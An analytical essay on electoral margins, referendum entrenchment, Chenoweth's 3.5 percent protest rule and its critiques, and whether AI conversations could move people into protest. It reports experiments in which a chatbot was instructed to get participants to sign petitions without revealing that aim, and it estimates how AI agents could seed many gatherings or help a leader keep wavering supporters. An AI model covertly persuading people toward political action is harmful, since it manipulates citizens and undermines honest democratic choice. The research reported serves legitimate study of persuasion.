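Tisza won eight more seats than it needed for a two-thirds majority. If it had won by a few points instead of 15, Hungary would probably have had a new government under its predecessor's constitution, with many of the old officials still in place. This partial lock-in is probably more common than a ruler nobody can vote out, and it depends on whether the winner gets two thirds of the seats.

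### When a bare majority can change the constitution

A referendum can settle a lasting change with half the votes plus one. Two recent examples had very different margins.

| Referendum | Yes | No | Margin | Switchers needed | Conversations needed at 2 lasting switchers per hundred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, April 2017 | 25,157,463 (51.4%) | 23,779,141 | 1,378,322 | 689,162 | 34.5 million, or 70% of voters |
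| Moldova, October 2024 | 749,719 (50.4%) | 739,155 | 10,564 | 5,283 | 264,000, or 18% of voters |

Turkey's voters approved a package of 18 amendments that abolished the office of prime minister and moved its powers to the president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Opposition parties demanded that the electoral board annul the result, partly because the board had decided on voting day to accept ballots without the official stamp. The margin was small as a percentage, but it came to nearly 1.4 million votes. At the assumed rate, the No campaign would have needed to talk with more than two thirds of the people who voted to change the result.

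Erdoğan also needed the votes of 330 of the 550 members of parliament to put the question on the ballot. His party had won 317 seats at the previous election, so it needed help from a nationalist party, and the amendments passed with 339 votes. In the 2017 referendum, 51.4 percent of voters approved them. A majority of the same size could not reverse them now unless three fifths of parliament (360 of what are now 600 seats) first voted to hold a referendum.

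Moldova's referendum wrote the goal of joining the European Union into the constitution. This entrenched a policy rather than a ruler, but the arithmetic is the same. Most people who voted inside the country opposed it, and Moldovans abroad supplied the winning margin. If about 5,300 people, or one voter in 280, had switched from yes to no, the referendum would have failed.

Persuasion by argument may not have been the largest influence on so close a vote. Before the referendum, Moldova's police said that a network managed from Russia had bribed more than 130,000 people to vote No and to support pro-Russian candidates. If that is right, the number of people offered money was about 12 times the margin by which the No side lost.

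Voters in both countries already had opinions about Erdoğan or about Russia and the EU. A leader who wants to win over voters with little effort would do better with a dull question about something like how parliament appoints judges. The government usually chooses the wording and the date.

### Why the American constitution is out of reach

An amendment to the US Constitution normally needs two thirds of both houses of Congress and then ratification by 38 of the 50 states. Even after winning both houses in November 2026, the Democrats are 30 seats short of two thirds in the House and 11 short in the Senate.

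The states are a harder obstacle. Suppose, generously, that every state legislature voted the way its people had voted for president. Trump won 31 states in 2024. To reach 38, Republicans would have needed to shift the margin in every state by about 11 points, enough to win Illinois. Democrats, starting from 19 states, would have needed more than 20 points. Even if everyone in the country talked to a persuasive bot, the margin would move by only about four points.

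Real state legislatures are harder to move than this, because most have two chambers and either can refuse to ratify. Thirteen states can block an amendment, and the 13 smallest have under 5 percent of the population. So no plausible shift in opinion on a disputed question, such as letting a president serve a third term, would win the 38 states needed.

An American leader who wants to entrench himself is therefore more likely to use means that don't need an amendment, such as redrawing districts or ignoring court rulings. The main electoral check on these is whether his own voters mind.

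### How many supporters desert an undemocratic candidate

Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, tested how much American voters mind undemocratic positions. In August and September 2018 they asked a nationally representative sample of 1,691 people to choose repeatedly between two invented candidates for a state legislature. They randomly varied each candidate's age, race, profession, party and policies. In some pairs, one candidate also held an undemocratic position, such as closing polling stations in areas that supported the other party, or saying that the governor should ignore rulings by judges the other party had appointed. The other candidate's profile included something harmless instead, such as having served on a scheduling committee.

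Nearly everyone says they support democracy, so stated support is a poor guide to what people will do. The experiment made respondents choose between democracy and other things they cared about, without telling them that this was its purpose.

When survey respondents chose between two hypothetical candidates, taking an undemocratic position reduced a candidate's vote share by an average of 11.7 percentage points, from 50 to 38.3 percent. But many of the pairs were unrealistic, for example because both candidates belonged to the same party. In pairs with the combinations of party and policy that voters usually see, the loss was only 3.5 points. About 13 percent of respondents were willing to abandon their own party's undemocratic candidate when that meant voting for the other party. Most respondents had correctly identified such practices as undemocratic in an earlier survey, so ignorance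 doesn't explain their choices.

This loss of vote share has nothing to do with Chenoweth's 3.5 percent for protest movements. The match is a coincidence.

If a candidate loses 3.5 points and all of those voters switch to the opponent, the margin shifts by seven points. A candidate who would otherwise have won by eight points still wins. In most House districts in 2026 the margin was wider than seven points, so this shift would not have changed the winner.

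Graham and Svolik also found evidence outside the survey. On the eve of a special election for Montana's only House seat in 2017, one of the candidates assaulted a journalist. Most people had already voted by post, so the researchers could compare the postal votes with those cast on the day. Voters crossed party lines to punish the candidate only in politically moderate precincts.

Later work mostly supports the conclusion that party loyalty weakens people's commitment to democracy, but researchers disagree about why. Using repeated surveys of the same Americans, Democracy Fund's *Democracy Hypocrisy* found that more than 80 percent said democracy was a good system, but fewer than half supported democratic norms consistently, and support fell when a norm got in the way of their party. Larry Bartels, interviewed for the Niskanen Center's *Why do Americans accept democratic backsliding?*, traced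 many Republicans' tolerance of undemocratic acts to ethnic antagonism more than to support for Trump.

The political scientist Suthan Krishnarajan disputes that voters knowingly trade democracy away. In his experiments, people tended to see an undemocratic act as democratic when they liked the policy it served. If he is right, fact-based persuasion might help, since some supporters don't think they are giving anything up. Janet Malzahn and Andrew Hall found that Republican candidates for statewide office in 2022 who denied the result of the 2020 election did two or three points worse than other Republicans. This is close to the 3.5-point penalty in the experiment, though the election deniers may have differed from other Republicans in other ways.

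In *Study finds Americans prize party loyalty over democratic principles* (2020), Svolik says the finding makes it less surprising that voters in younger democracies such as Turkey, Hungary and Venezuela failed to stop aspiring autocrats. Hungarian voters removed Orbán six years later, but the election result alone cannot show how many were motivated by democracy rather than prices or corruption.

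### Keeping supporters instead of converting opponents

Suppose a leader won her last election 54 percent to 46 percent and has since packed the courts. If 13 percent of her supporters, or about seven of every hundred voters, now switch to her opponent, she loses 53 to 47. If only 3.5 of every hundred voters switch, she wins 50.5 to 49.5. In the first case, she could stay in office by keeping four of the seven defectors, which would give her a 51 to 49 win without converting any opponents.

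This is easier than most of the persuasion that campaigns attempt. The leader probably already has her supporters' phone numbers, and they are more likely to open a message from her than from a stranger. She is also asking them to do what they did last time.

She may not even have to persuade voters that what she did to the courts was right. In Graham and Svolik's experiment, an undemocratic candidate lost 12.9 points among voters who saw little difference between the two candidates' policies, but 3.0 among those who saw the greatest difference. A message that makes the opponent seem more threatening could therefore keep people loyal even if they disapprove of what she did. Nobody has yet tested whether an AI conversation can do this.

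The opposition has to persuade the same few people of the opposite, that it would not be so bad. Hungary's left-wing parties never convinced enough Fidesz voters of this, but a former Fidesz insider did.

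## The 3.5 percent figure for protest movements

A leader who has rewritten the rules, or who keeps enough of her own voters, may be impossible to remove at an election, but her opponents can still try to force her out by mass protest. In 2013 the political scientist Erica Chenoweth reported that no resistance campaign since 1900 had failed once 3.5 percent of the population took an active part. The figure has become "kind of a golden rule" among activists, as an organiser put it in Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025). It is based on about ten campaigns, and Chenoweth has since identified two movements that exceeded 3.5 percent and failed.

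### From 5 percent to 3.5 percent

An earlier estimate was higher. In *The Rebel's Dilemma* (1995), the political scientist Mark Lichbach proposed that 5 percent of a population could topple a government. He also thought no opposition could mobilise more than that, because of free riding. Everyone gets the new government whether or not they fought for it, so each person is tempted to leave the danger to others.

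At a workshop in 2006, Chenoweth, then a doctoral student, argued that peaceful protest could not overthrow a dictator, and Maria Stephan suggested testing the claim. They assembled data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006, each with at least 1,000 observed participants. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), they reported that 53 percent of the nonviolent campaigns had succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones.

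The 3.5 percent figure came after the book. In *The success of nonviolent civil resistance*, a 2013 talk in Colorado, Chenoweth said that every campaign that passed 3.5 percent of the population had been nonviolent and that many had won with far fewer people. In the United States at the time, 3.5 percent of the population was about 11 million people.

### What counts as a campaign, a success and a crowd

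The data cover only campaigns that tried to overthrow a government, end a foreign occupation or break away from a state, which researchers call maximalist aims. The data exclude a march against a new law, however large. They also exclude a single riot, because a campaign has to be a connected series of mass actions.

According to the Commons Library, an online collection for campaigners, a campaign counted as a success if it fully achieved its stated goals within a year of its peak and had a discernible effect on the outcome. For peak participation, the researchers usually took the size of the largest demonstration or, for an armed group, the maximum number of fighters. Chenoweth's talk referred to "active and sustained participation", but the researchers measured participation at its peak. Chenoweth told Krugman (2025), in *Talking With Erica Chenoweth*, that most of the large campaigns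 did keep going for a long time.

These definitions can matter a great deal. Poland's Solidarity movement had 10 million members, more than a quarter of the population, within months of the 1980 strikes. The government imposed martial law in December 1981, and Solidarity did not win until 1989. The membership total would not count as peak participation, because union members are not a crowd at an event. If it did count, Solidarity's victory would have come years after the one-year limit.

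Campaigns counted as "nonviolent" can also include some violence. Convergence's *Magic Numbers Are No Shortcut to Strategy*, a critique aimed at left-wing organisers, points out that the data classify campaigns by their main method. Protesters in Belgrade in 2000 broke through police lines with a bulldozer and set fire to the parliament building, but their campaign still counts as primarily nonviolent. A movement counts as violent only if it takes up arms and fights something like a war.

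### Ten successes in a row

The critique in Convergence also gives the best available indication of how many campaigns passed 3.5 percent. The eleventh-largest campaign in the data, the Palestinian uprising against Israeli occupation, mobilised an estimated 150,000 people in 1990, or 3.45 percent, and failed. So only about ten campaigns passed the threshold, which Chenoweth set just above the largest failed campaign. If 2,000 more Palestinians had taken part, the rule would have had an exception from the beginning.

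Ten successes and no failures could occur even if the risk of failure were fairly high. If each campaign above the 3.5 percent threshold had a 10 percent chance of failing, all ten would succeed about one time in three (0.9^10). The table repeats this calculation for other failure rates.

| Chance that a campaign above the line fails | Chance that all ten succeed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 60% |
| 10% | 35% |
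| 20% | 11% |
| 26% | 5% |
| 47%, the rate for all nonviolent campaigns | 0.2% |

At 95 percent confidence, the data rule out only failure rates above about 26 percent. Lowering that limit to 5 percent would take 59 successes in a row, or about six hundred years at ten per century.

The last row supports Chenoweth, though. If very large campaigns failed as often as other nonviolent ones, the chance of ten straight successes would be only about 1 in 570. Crowd size and success are almost certainly correlated. But the ten cases can't establish that movements above 3.5 percent never fail, or that anything special happens at that level.

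Movements can also succeed with less than 3.5 percent participation. The data contain 106 nonviolent campaigns, of which about 56 succeeded. If ten of those successes were the only campaigns above 3.5 percent, about 46 of the other 96 succeeded, or nearly half.

The figure is also less precise than it looks. Convergence describes many of the participation numbers as rough estimates that amount to guesswork, especially for the earlier decades. It can even be unclear which population to divide by. The numbers for the Palestinian uprising imply a population of about 4.3 million, but only about two million people lived in the West Bank and Gaza in 1990. If those two million are the right base, the uprising mobilised about 7.5 percent and is a clear case of a movement that passed 3.5 percent and failed. The published share may be based on the population of Israel, which was closer to 4.3 million.

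### Bahrain, Brunei and Chenoweth's second thoughts

Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, calls the rule "a tendency, rather than a law", mainly because of Bahrain, where a movement that began in 2011 had decisively failed by 2014 even though more than 6 percent of the population took part at its peak. Chenoweth also says that most successful nonviolent mass movements never reached 3.5 percent.

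Another exception is Brunei, where about 4,000 people, roughly 4 percent of the population, joined an armed rebellion in 1962. Chenoweth told Krugman that both countries were small monarchies with powerful foreign allies. That may well explain the failures, but the explanation was proposed afterwards, and two cases are too few to test it. The Brunei rebellion also falls within the years that the original data covered. The researchers had either missed it or recorded a smaller share, since the 2013 talk said that no campaign above 3.5 percent had failed or been violent.

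Chenoweth counts later campaigns in Egypt and Sudan as successes above the 3.5 percent threshold, bringing the total to at least twelve successes and two failures. If those were all the cases, one in seven would have failed, and the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 43 percent.

Chenoweth also says that the figure describes past movements and is not necessarily a target for new ones. None of the organisers in the data were trying to reach 3.5 percent. They reached it after building alliances, training people and negotiating, and the crowd was a sign that this work had gone well. A group that turns out 3.5 percent for one day without such preparation might lack the strength that the number used to indicate. Krugman compared this to the economics saying that "empirical regularities work perfectly until people notice them, and then they stop working."

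Protest has also become less successful since the original data ended. Chenoweth and Shay (2022) found in *Updating nonviolent campaigns* that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns had declined since 2001. Chenoweth told Krugman that in the best years, more than 60 percent of nonviolent campaigns against autocratic governments had succeeded. Harvard's Ash Center reports in *Nonviolent Action Lab* that about 90 percent of mass movements for democracy since 2010 have been defeated. The two rates may not cover the same kinds of movement, but the fall is too large for that to explain all of it.

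Chenoweth's *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) attributes the decline partly to cleverer governments and partly to changes in the movements themselves. *Only a moment in time* (Dahl and colleagues, 2026) also found that the effect of mass mobilisation on transitions to democracy has varied over time. The ten original successes therefore come from a period when governments were probably easier to bring down than they are now.

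### How a crowd reaches the people a ruler depends on

A few percent of the population cannot physically overpower a state that is willing to shoot. Commons Library gives three reasons why a crowd of that size may still win. It disrupts the economy and makes governing harder, it reveals and builds sympathy among people who stay at home, and it can lead members of the elite to defect by convincing them that the government will fall.

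Defection is probably the most important of these. Scholars of civil resistance call the groups a ruler relies on "pillars of support". They include businesses, unions and churches as well as officials and police. A defector need not join the protesters. Chenoweth's examples include people who resign, refuse an instruction or stop cooperating. In the 2013 talk, Chenoweth described police in Belgrade in 2000 who disobeyed an order to fire on demonstrators. One of them explained, "I knew my kids would be in the crowd."

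The size of a crowd may matter because police officers are more likely to have someone to worry about in a larger one. Suppose an officer has 100 relatives, friends and neighbours, and protesters come evenly from the whole population. If 0.1 percent of the country is protesting, the officer has a 10 percent chance of knowing someone in the crowd. At 1 percent the chance is 63 percent, and at 3.5 percent it is 97 percent. The chance rises gradually, with no jump at 3.5 percent.

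But protesters rarely come evenly from the whole population. In Bahrain most belonged to the Shia majority, while the security forces were overwhelmingly Sunni and included many men recruited abroad. The Saudi government then sent troops, who were unlikely to have children in the crowd. Chenoweth says it did this to avoid defections.

A much smaller crowd can be enough if it quickly persuades the people around a leader. When South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law one night in December 2024, trade unions called on people to go to the parliament and threatened a general strike. In Chenoweth's account, this convinced the generals and others around Yoon that the attempt would fail. Only a few thousand people were outside the parliament, well under a tenth of a percent of the population. Legislators also voted that night to end martial law, so the crowd was not the only pressure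 on Yoon, but it helped stop the self-coup within hours.

Defection by soldiers does not always lead to democracy. Chenoweth counts some of the Egyptian protests of 2012 and 2013 among the successes above 3.5 percent. Those protests ended with the army removing Mohamed Morsi, the elected president. General Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, who led the removal, became president the following year. The campaign counts as a success because the protesters achieved their goal of removing Morsi, but the very large crowd also helped a general take power.

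Protest campaigns seem less likely to succeed the longer they last. *A long walk to freedom?* (Williamson, 2018) analysed 250 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1945 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns had an advantage only in their first several years, because participants gradually went home and security forces became less likely to defect. The "colour revolutions" in Serbia, Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan between 2000 and 2005 each took no more than a few months of mass protest. Chenoweth says that the average successful campaign takes a few years. Both can be true if many campaigns win quickly and a few very long ones raise the average.

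### Do crowds win, or do winners draw crowds?

The same data can also be read another way. People may join in large numbers because the government is already collapsing, in which case the movement's coming success partly explains the size of the crowd. In *The 3.5% fallacy* (2025), a post on the blog Politics Outdoors, a political scientist asks under what circumstances so many people could protest nonviolently. A government that allows it may be unusually weak or unusually reluctant to shoot.

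Chenoweth's own account of why people join fits this reading quite well. In the talk, Chenoweth imagines a neighbour's invitation to a demonstration at eight o'clock in a repressive country. Chenoweth would look out of the window at half past eight, stay in if there were six people in the square, and perhaps join if there were 6,000. When people decide this way, a movement grows because its chances have improved. Once enough people learn that others also want the government gone, change can be extremely fast, as it was in East Germany in 1989.

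A president who expects a huge crowd next week may resign before it forms, and the campaign is then recorded as a success with low peak turnout. This would make size look less important than it is, the opposite of the effect of late joiners.

To separate cause from effect, a researcher needs crowds that differed in size for reasons unrelated to the movement's strength, such as rain. On 15 April 2009 the conservative Tea Party movement held rallies across the United States, and it rained on some of them. The economist Andreas Madestam and colleagues found that places with good weather had stronger local movements afterwards and cast more Republican votes in 2010. So crowds can have an effect of their own, at least on votes in a democracy. Nobody has a similar test for the fall of a dictator, where both explanations are probably partly true. A growing crowd makes officials doubt the ruler,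 and their visible doubts bring out more people.

### Missing failures and disputed statistics

In *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (2020), the political scientist Alexei Anisin argued that the data omit some failed nonviolent uprisings and many successful violent revolutions. He also thought the data misclassify campaigns in which unarmed people used sticks and stones or burned cars, since this violence was sometimes pivotal.

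Some cases were certainly missing. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, cites earlier work by Fabrice Lehoucq, who found 13 overlooked campaigns in South America. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded. A peaceful movement that fails early may leave little trace, whereas newspapers and historians notice a civil war even if the rebels lose. According to Dworschak, Chenoweth acknowledged the omissions but replied that Lehoucq may have used different criteria for inclusion. Chenoweth and Stephan had also tried an extreme test in their book, treating half of all the violent campaigns as failed nonviolent ones, and violence still did not prove more successful. Dworschak calls this a useful first step, but the test ignores other differences between the campaigns.

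*Learning from criticisms of civil resistance* (Onken, Shemia-Goeke and Martin, 2021) treats Anisin's criticism as helpful and uses it to examine the strengths and weaknesses of the approach. Chenoweth and Shay corrected known coding errors and added new cases in a dataset covering 1945 to 2013. Chenoweth's later work partly agrees with Anisin on unarmed violence. It finds that organised armed violence seems to hurt an otherwise nonviolent movement, while the effects of riots and similar acts are more ambiguous.

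Anisin's objection weakens the 3.5 percent figure less than it weakens the claim that peaceful campaigns succeed twice as often as violent ones. Historians can overlook a failed march of 2,000 people, but they are unlikely to miss a failed movement of one person in 30, except in a very small country such as Brunei.

The statistics behind the claim about nonviolence drew new criticism in 2026. Dworschak had already found that adding a single failed nonviolent campaign could, on average, overturn the book's main result. He had also found that the book reported nonviolence as highly significant, meaning unlikely to be a chance result, in three of its eight statistical models, although the test had combined nonviolence with the number of participants. Nonviolence alone was not significant in those models.

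Crabtree and Holbein (2026) say in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* that some results were misreported in ways that favoured civil resistance, and that others disappear after modest changes to the models. They conclude that the data give no clear basis for saying that nonviolent campaigns are substantially more effective, but stress that this is not evidence that nonviolence backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan published an erratum and 13 pages of corrected tables, last updated in April 2026.

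This dispute is about whether peaceful movements succeed more often than violent ones, and neither re-analysis tests the 3.5 percent figure. Dworschak's result is what one would expect if peaceful campaigns win mainly because they are larger, in which case the link between size and success would still hold. But the figure depends on the same data, so errors in the participation numbers would affect it too.

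### Does the figure apply to democracies?

Extinction Rebellion, the climate protest group founded in Britain, adopted the figure as a guide to changing government policy. Matthews (2020) objected in *Social movements and the (mis)use of research* that the data are mainly about overthrowing autocratic governments and so do not apply to policy change in liberal democracies. He meant the criticism to help the group make its strategy more effective.

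Chenoweth largely accepts the point and warns that the findings may not apply to movements with other kinds of goals. Better evidence now exists for checking this. Chenoweth and Kang's *The Major Episodes of Contention (MEC) data project* describes 2,734 campaigns between 1955 and 2018, including some that wanted reform rather than a new government.

An elected government can ignore a very large crowd, since marchers have no more votes than people who stay home. On 15 February 2003, between 750,000 people (the police estimate) and two million (the organisers' highest estimate) marched in London against the coming invasion of Iraq. That was between 1.3 and 3.4 percent of the British population. Britain joined the invasion the next month, and Tony Blair's government won the next election.

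For separatist movements, the percentage again depends on which population is the denominator. In September 2014 Barcelona's city police counted 1.8 million people at a rally for Catalan independence, while the Spanish government estimated about 500,000. The police count is 24 percent of Catalonia's population and 3.9 percent of Spain's, and the government's estimate is 7 percent of Catalonia's and 1 percent of Spain's. Catalonia is still part of Spain, so the movement is an exception to the 3.5 percent rule by every one of these measures except the last.

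### The figure in people

The next table gives 3.5 percent of each country's population as a number of people, alongside the number of voters who could have reversed a close result there by switching sides.

| Country | Population | 3.5 percent | Switchers who could have reversed a close result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 342 million | 12 million | 114,900 (2024 presidential election) |
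| Turkey | 86 million | 3 million | 689,162 (2017 referendum) |
| Hungary | 9.5 million | 330,000 | 29 (Fidesz's two-thirds majority in 2014) |
| Moldova | 2.4 million | 84,000 | 5,283 (2024 referendum) |

In the United States, reaching 3.5 percent of the population would take about a hundred times as many protesters as the number of voters who would have had to switch to change the result of the 2024 presidential election. This comparison makes elections look easier to swing than they are, because those voters had to live in three particular states and nobody knew beforehand which voters would matter. Protesters can come from anywhere, though a crowd in the capital probably worries a government more than the same number of people spread over a thousand towns.

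Hungary's government changed after Fidesz lost the April 2026 election, though no demonstration had come close to 330,000 people, or 3.5 percent of the population. The largest recent one was probably the Budapest Pride march of June 2025, which went ahead despite a police ban and drew between 100,000 and 200,000 people, or 1 to 2 percent of the population.

### No Kings and Belgrade

American organisers have openly aimed for the figure. After the "No Kings" protests of 28 March 2026, The New Arab's *Why are anti-Trump protesters talking about 'the 3.5 percent rule'?* (2026) reported that "We're trying to reach 3.5 percent" is a common refrain before big demonstrations against Donald Trump.

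Estimates for the earlier rounds fall well short of 12 million. For 14 June 2025, the Crowd Counting Consortium, which Chenoweth helps to run, estimated between 2 million and 4.8 million people at more than 2,150 events, according to the Harvard Kennedy School. Organisers claimed nearly 7 million for 18 October, which is still about 5 million short.

| Protest | Who counted | Participants | Share of population |
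|---|---|---|---|
| No Kings, 14 June 2025 | Crowd Counting Consortium | 2 to 4.8 million | 0.6 to 1.4% |
| No Kings, 18 October 2025 | Organisers | Nearly 7 million | 2% |
| Belgrade, 15 March 2025 | Serbian interior ministry | 107,000 | 1.6% |
| Belgrade, 15 March 2025 | Archive of Public Gatherings, an independent group | 275,000 to 325,000 | 4.2 to 4.9% |

The protests did not remove Trump, and the original data would have included them only if they had aimed to bring down the government outside the electoral calendar. Chenoweth says that a single day of mass protest can shift election results modestly, but no one can tell from a result alone how much of a swing the marchers caused. The protests may have had a clearer effect on institutions. In October 2025, Chenoweth pointed to a Chamber of Commerce lawsuit against the administration and to airports that refused to show a government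 video, though neither was necessarily a response to the protests.

Serbia came closer to testing the rule. Students began protesting after a concrete canopy at the Novi Sad railway station collapsed in November 2024 and killed 16 people. They blamed the collapse on corruption. In Serbia, 3.5 percent of the population is about 230,000 people. The movement's largest rally, in Belgrade on 15 March 2025, was well above that number by the independent count and less than half of it by the government's count.

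Prime Minister Miloš Vučević had announced his resignation in January, before the largest crowd gathered. A new government under Đuro Macut, a professor of medicine, took office in April, but President Aleksandar Vučić stayed in office and his party still dominated the government. In March the students were demanding documents and prosecutions, and only in May did they also call for early parliamentary elections. If the Belgrade rally was the peak, the movement did not yet have the kind of goal that the original data cover.

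## How many people persuasion could move into or out of protest

Most people who agree with a protest never attend it. By the organisers' count, nearly 7 million Americans joined the No Kings protests in October 2025, when well over 100 million adults disapproved of Donald Trump. Persuasion could therefore enlarge a protest without changing anyone's opinion of the president, by getting more of the people who already disapprove of him to attend. Recent experiments suggest that AI conversations can get people to act, at least when the act is easy.

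### What people did after talking to a chatbot

Hackenburg and colleagues ran two experiments on political action with 14,779 British adults, in September 2025 and March 2026. Participants chatted for about seven minutes with a leading AI model, which had instructions to get them to sign a real petition without revealing that aim. The petitions supported causes such as nuclear disarmament, ending child poverty and better treatment of pigs. A comparison group chatted about a neutral topic like recycling.

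The persuasive chat raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

The first experiment also measured other acts, and the chat had much less effect on those that required money or effort. Participants chose, at no cost to themselves, whether to redirect money raised for the petition's sponsor to a different charity, and the chat made them 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave it with the sponsor. They could also give away part of a bonus of between 50p and £4, and the chat led them to give 8p more. They could also click the screen up to 100 times, earning 3p for the sponsor with each click. The chat led them to make 2.3 more clicks, worth about 7p, but this effect was no longer statistically significant when the child poverty petition was excluded.

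Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 versions of the chatbot in the first experiment and eight persuasion strategies in the second. The ones that changed opinions most were no better than the others at getting signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinion and the worst way to get them to sign, though it still gained 16 signatures per hundred people. Asking people to plan when, where and how they would act gained 21, and letting the AI choose freely among all the strategies gained nearly 24. Opinion change may not have correlated with signing because the strategies differed too little in their effect on signing.

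The more useful result for protest is that the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the petition, while opinions changed mostly among people who had not. This comes from an exploratory analysis, but it makes sense, because someone who already agrees only needs to be prompted to act.

In Hackenburg and colleagues' charity experiment, AI also did better than canvassers from a professional firm at getting people to donate money. The chatbot told people what an individual donation achieves.

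### From a signature to a street

People can sign a petition alone, without getting up, a minute after hearing the argument, but to join a march they have to remember to go on the day, travel into town and give up an afternoon. Where the police make arrests, marchers also take a risk that depends on how many others turn up, which they can't know when they leave home.

Some people drop out at each of these steps, even when the march is legal. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, surveyed students at a Hong Kong university a week before the annual pro-democracy march of 1 July 2016. About 17 percent said they would go or probably would, and 3 percent went. Turnout that year was unusually low, perhaps because a bookseller whom the mainland authorities had detained decided that morning not to lead the march, fearing for his safety. In a year with higher turnout,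 more than one in six of the students who planned to go might have gone.

American organisers claimed a turnout of roughly 2 percent of the population in October 2025. To reach 3.5 percent, they would need about 5.1 million more people, all on the same day.

| Extra marchers per 100 conversations | Conversations needed | Share of the 260 million US adults |
|---|---|---|
| 20, if marching were as easy as signing | 26 million | 10% |
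| 10 | 51 million | 20% |
| 3.5, if 20 agree to go and about one in six does | 147 million | 56% |
| 1 | 513 million | 197% |

If every hundred conversations produced one extra marcher, organisers would need to talk to more people than live in the country to make up the shortfall. If every hundred produced ten, they would need to talk to a fifth of all adults. Campaign bots have reached about 1 percent of the people they texted. If an organiser's bot texted every adult in the country and reached the same share, it would hold 2.6 million conversations. At ten marchers per hundred conversations, that would bring out 260,000 people, a twentieth of the shortfall.

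Ten per hundred is also hard to achieve. Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2021), in *Persistent Political Engagement*, offered a random group of Hong Kong students HK$350 (about US$45) for a five-minute task at the 2017 march that involved helping to estimate its size. The offer raised attendance by about ten percentage points, so a conversation would have to work as well as $45 did to bring out one person in ten.

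The organisers have one advantage over a candidate, because they can ignore everyone who disagrees with them. If half of all adults already oppose the government, there are 130 million possible recruits, and four more in every hundred of them would have to turn out for the crowd to reach 3.5 percent. The organisers also have some of these people on their mailing lists.

### When one person decides the size of the crowd

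These calculations assume that each person decides independently. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) instead assumes that each person's decision depends on what others do. In its example of a riot, each person has a threshold, which is the share of the group they would have to see rioting before they joined. Someone with a threshold of 0 percent would start a riot alone, while someone with a threshold of 90 percent would join only after nearly everyone else had.

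In Granovetter's example, 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, where a threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before a person joins in. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins, then the person with a threshold of 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would be willing to be second, and the riot would end with one rioter. Granovetter points out that a newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical.

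A persuader who faces the stalled crowd could get very different results from different changes.

| Change to the stalled crowd | Fall in the average threshold | Rioters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| One person's threshold falls from 2 to 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| The 50 most reluctant people's thresholds each fall by 10 | 5 | 1 |

The second change is 500 times as large as the first, on average, and achieves nothing.

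Thresholds in a real population are more likely to follow a bell curve, and Granovetter showed that the outcome can jump there too. Suppose the thresholds in a very large crowd have an average of 35 and a standard deviation of 12. Practically nobody riots. If a persuader lowers everyone's threshold by ten points, about 4% of the crowd riots, but if the persuader lowers it by eleven, everyone does. Someone watching the crowd would see almost no effect from the first ten points and would have no warning that one more would make everyone riot.

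### Why nobody can schedule a cascade

To start a chain like this on purpose, a persuader has to know where the gap is, but people's thresholds aren't visible. Even someone who knew how thresholds were distributed across a whole city couldn't predict what a particular crowd would do. Granovetter imagined a city with equal numbers of people at each threshold from 0 to 99, and drew crowds of 100 from it at random. In 37 percent of the crowds, nobody had a threshold of 0, so nobody rioted. In another 14 percent, exactly one person had a threshold of 0 and nobody had a threshold of 1, so that person rioted alone. About half of the crowds would therefore produce at most one rioter, while others from the same city would produce many more.

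Friendships can also affect whether someone joins. Granovetter considered a man with a threshold of 50 percent who sees 48 of 100 people rioting and so stays out. If 20 of the 100 are his friends, 15 of those friends are rioting, and he counts each friend as two people, the rioters make up 52.5 percent of the crowd by his count, and he joins.

The economist Timur Kuran added another reason, drawn largely from the East European revolutions of 1989. People under a repressive government hide their opposition from pollsters and neighbours, so a country can be close to an uprising without anyone, including the opposition, knowing it. A revolution looks inevitable afterwards because people then say openly what they had thought all along.

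Cantoni and colleagues measured some of this concealment. When they asked Hong Kong students directly, 22 percent said they supported using violence to win political rights. They gave other students a list of statements and asked only how many they agreed with, so that nobody could tell which ones. From these answers they estimated that about 39 percent supported violence. The same method found no significant concealment of support for Hong Kong's independence, which 47 percent admitted to.

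People don't follow their thresholds exactly, either. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in the group, and so easier to predict. This is plausible, since someone who joins at random can fill a gap in thresholds that would otherwise have stopped the protest from growing. Real crowds may therefore be less sensitive to small changes than Granovetter's hypothetical crowd of 100.

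A persuader who can't steer one crowd can still try to start many. If each gathering independently has a 10 percent chance of growing into something large, ten gatherings give a 65 percent chance that at least one will. AI agents could make this easy by inviting people to small gatherings in hundreds of towns. The persuader would have little control over which one grew or what its participants later demanded. Someone else may benefit, as a general did from the Egyptian protests of 2013.

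### Telling people how many others will go

Persuaders could also try to set off a cascade by telling people that more of their neighbours will march than they expect. Cantoni and colleagues tested this with 1,234 of the Hong Kong students. The day before the 2016 march, they told a randomly chosen two thirds of them that 17 percent of the students surveyed planned to attend.

Students who had guessed a lower figure learned from this that the march would be bigger than they had thought. They raised their estimates of turnout, but their own attendance fell by about two percentage points, from 3.5 percent. Students who had guessed a higher figure learned that the march would be smaller, and their attendance rose by more than six points, from 0.9 percent. The evidence is strong for the rise and weaker for the fall, but both go against Granovetter's model, in which a larger crowd always draws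 more people in.

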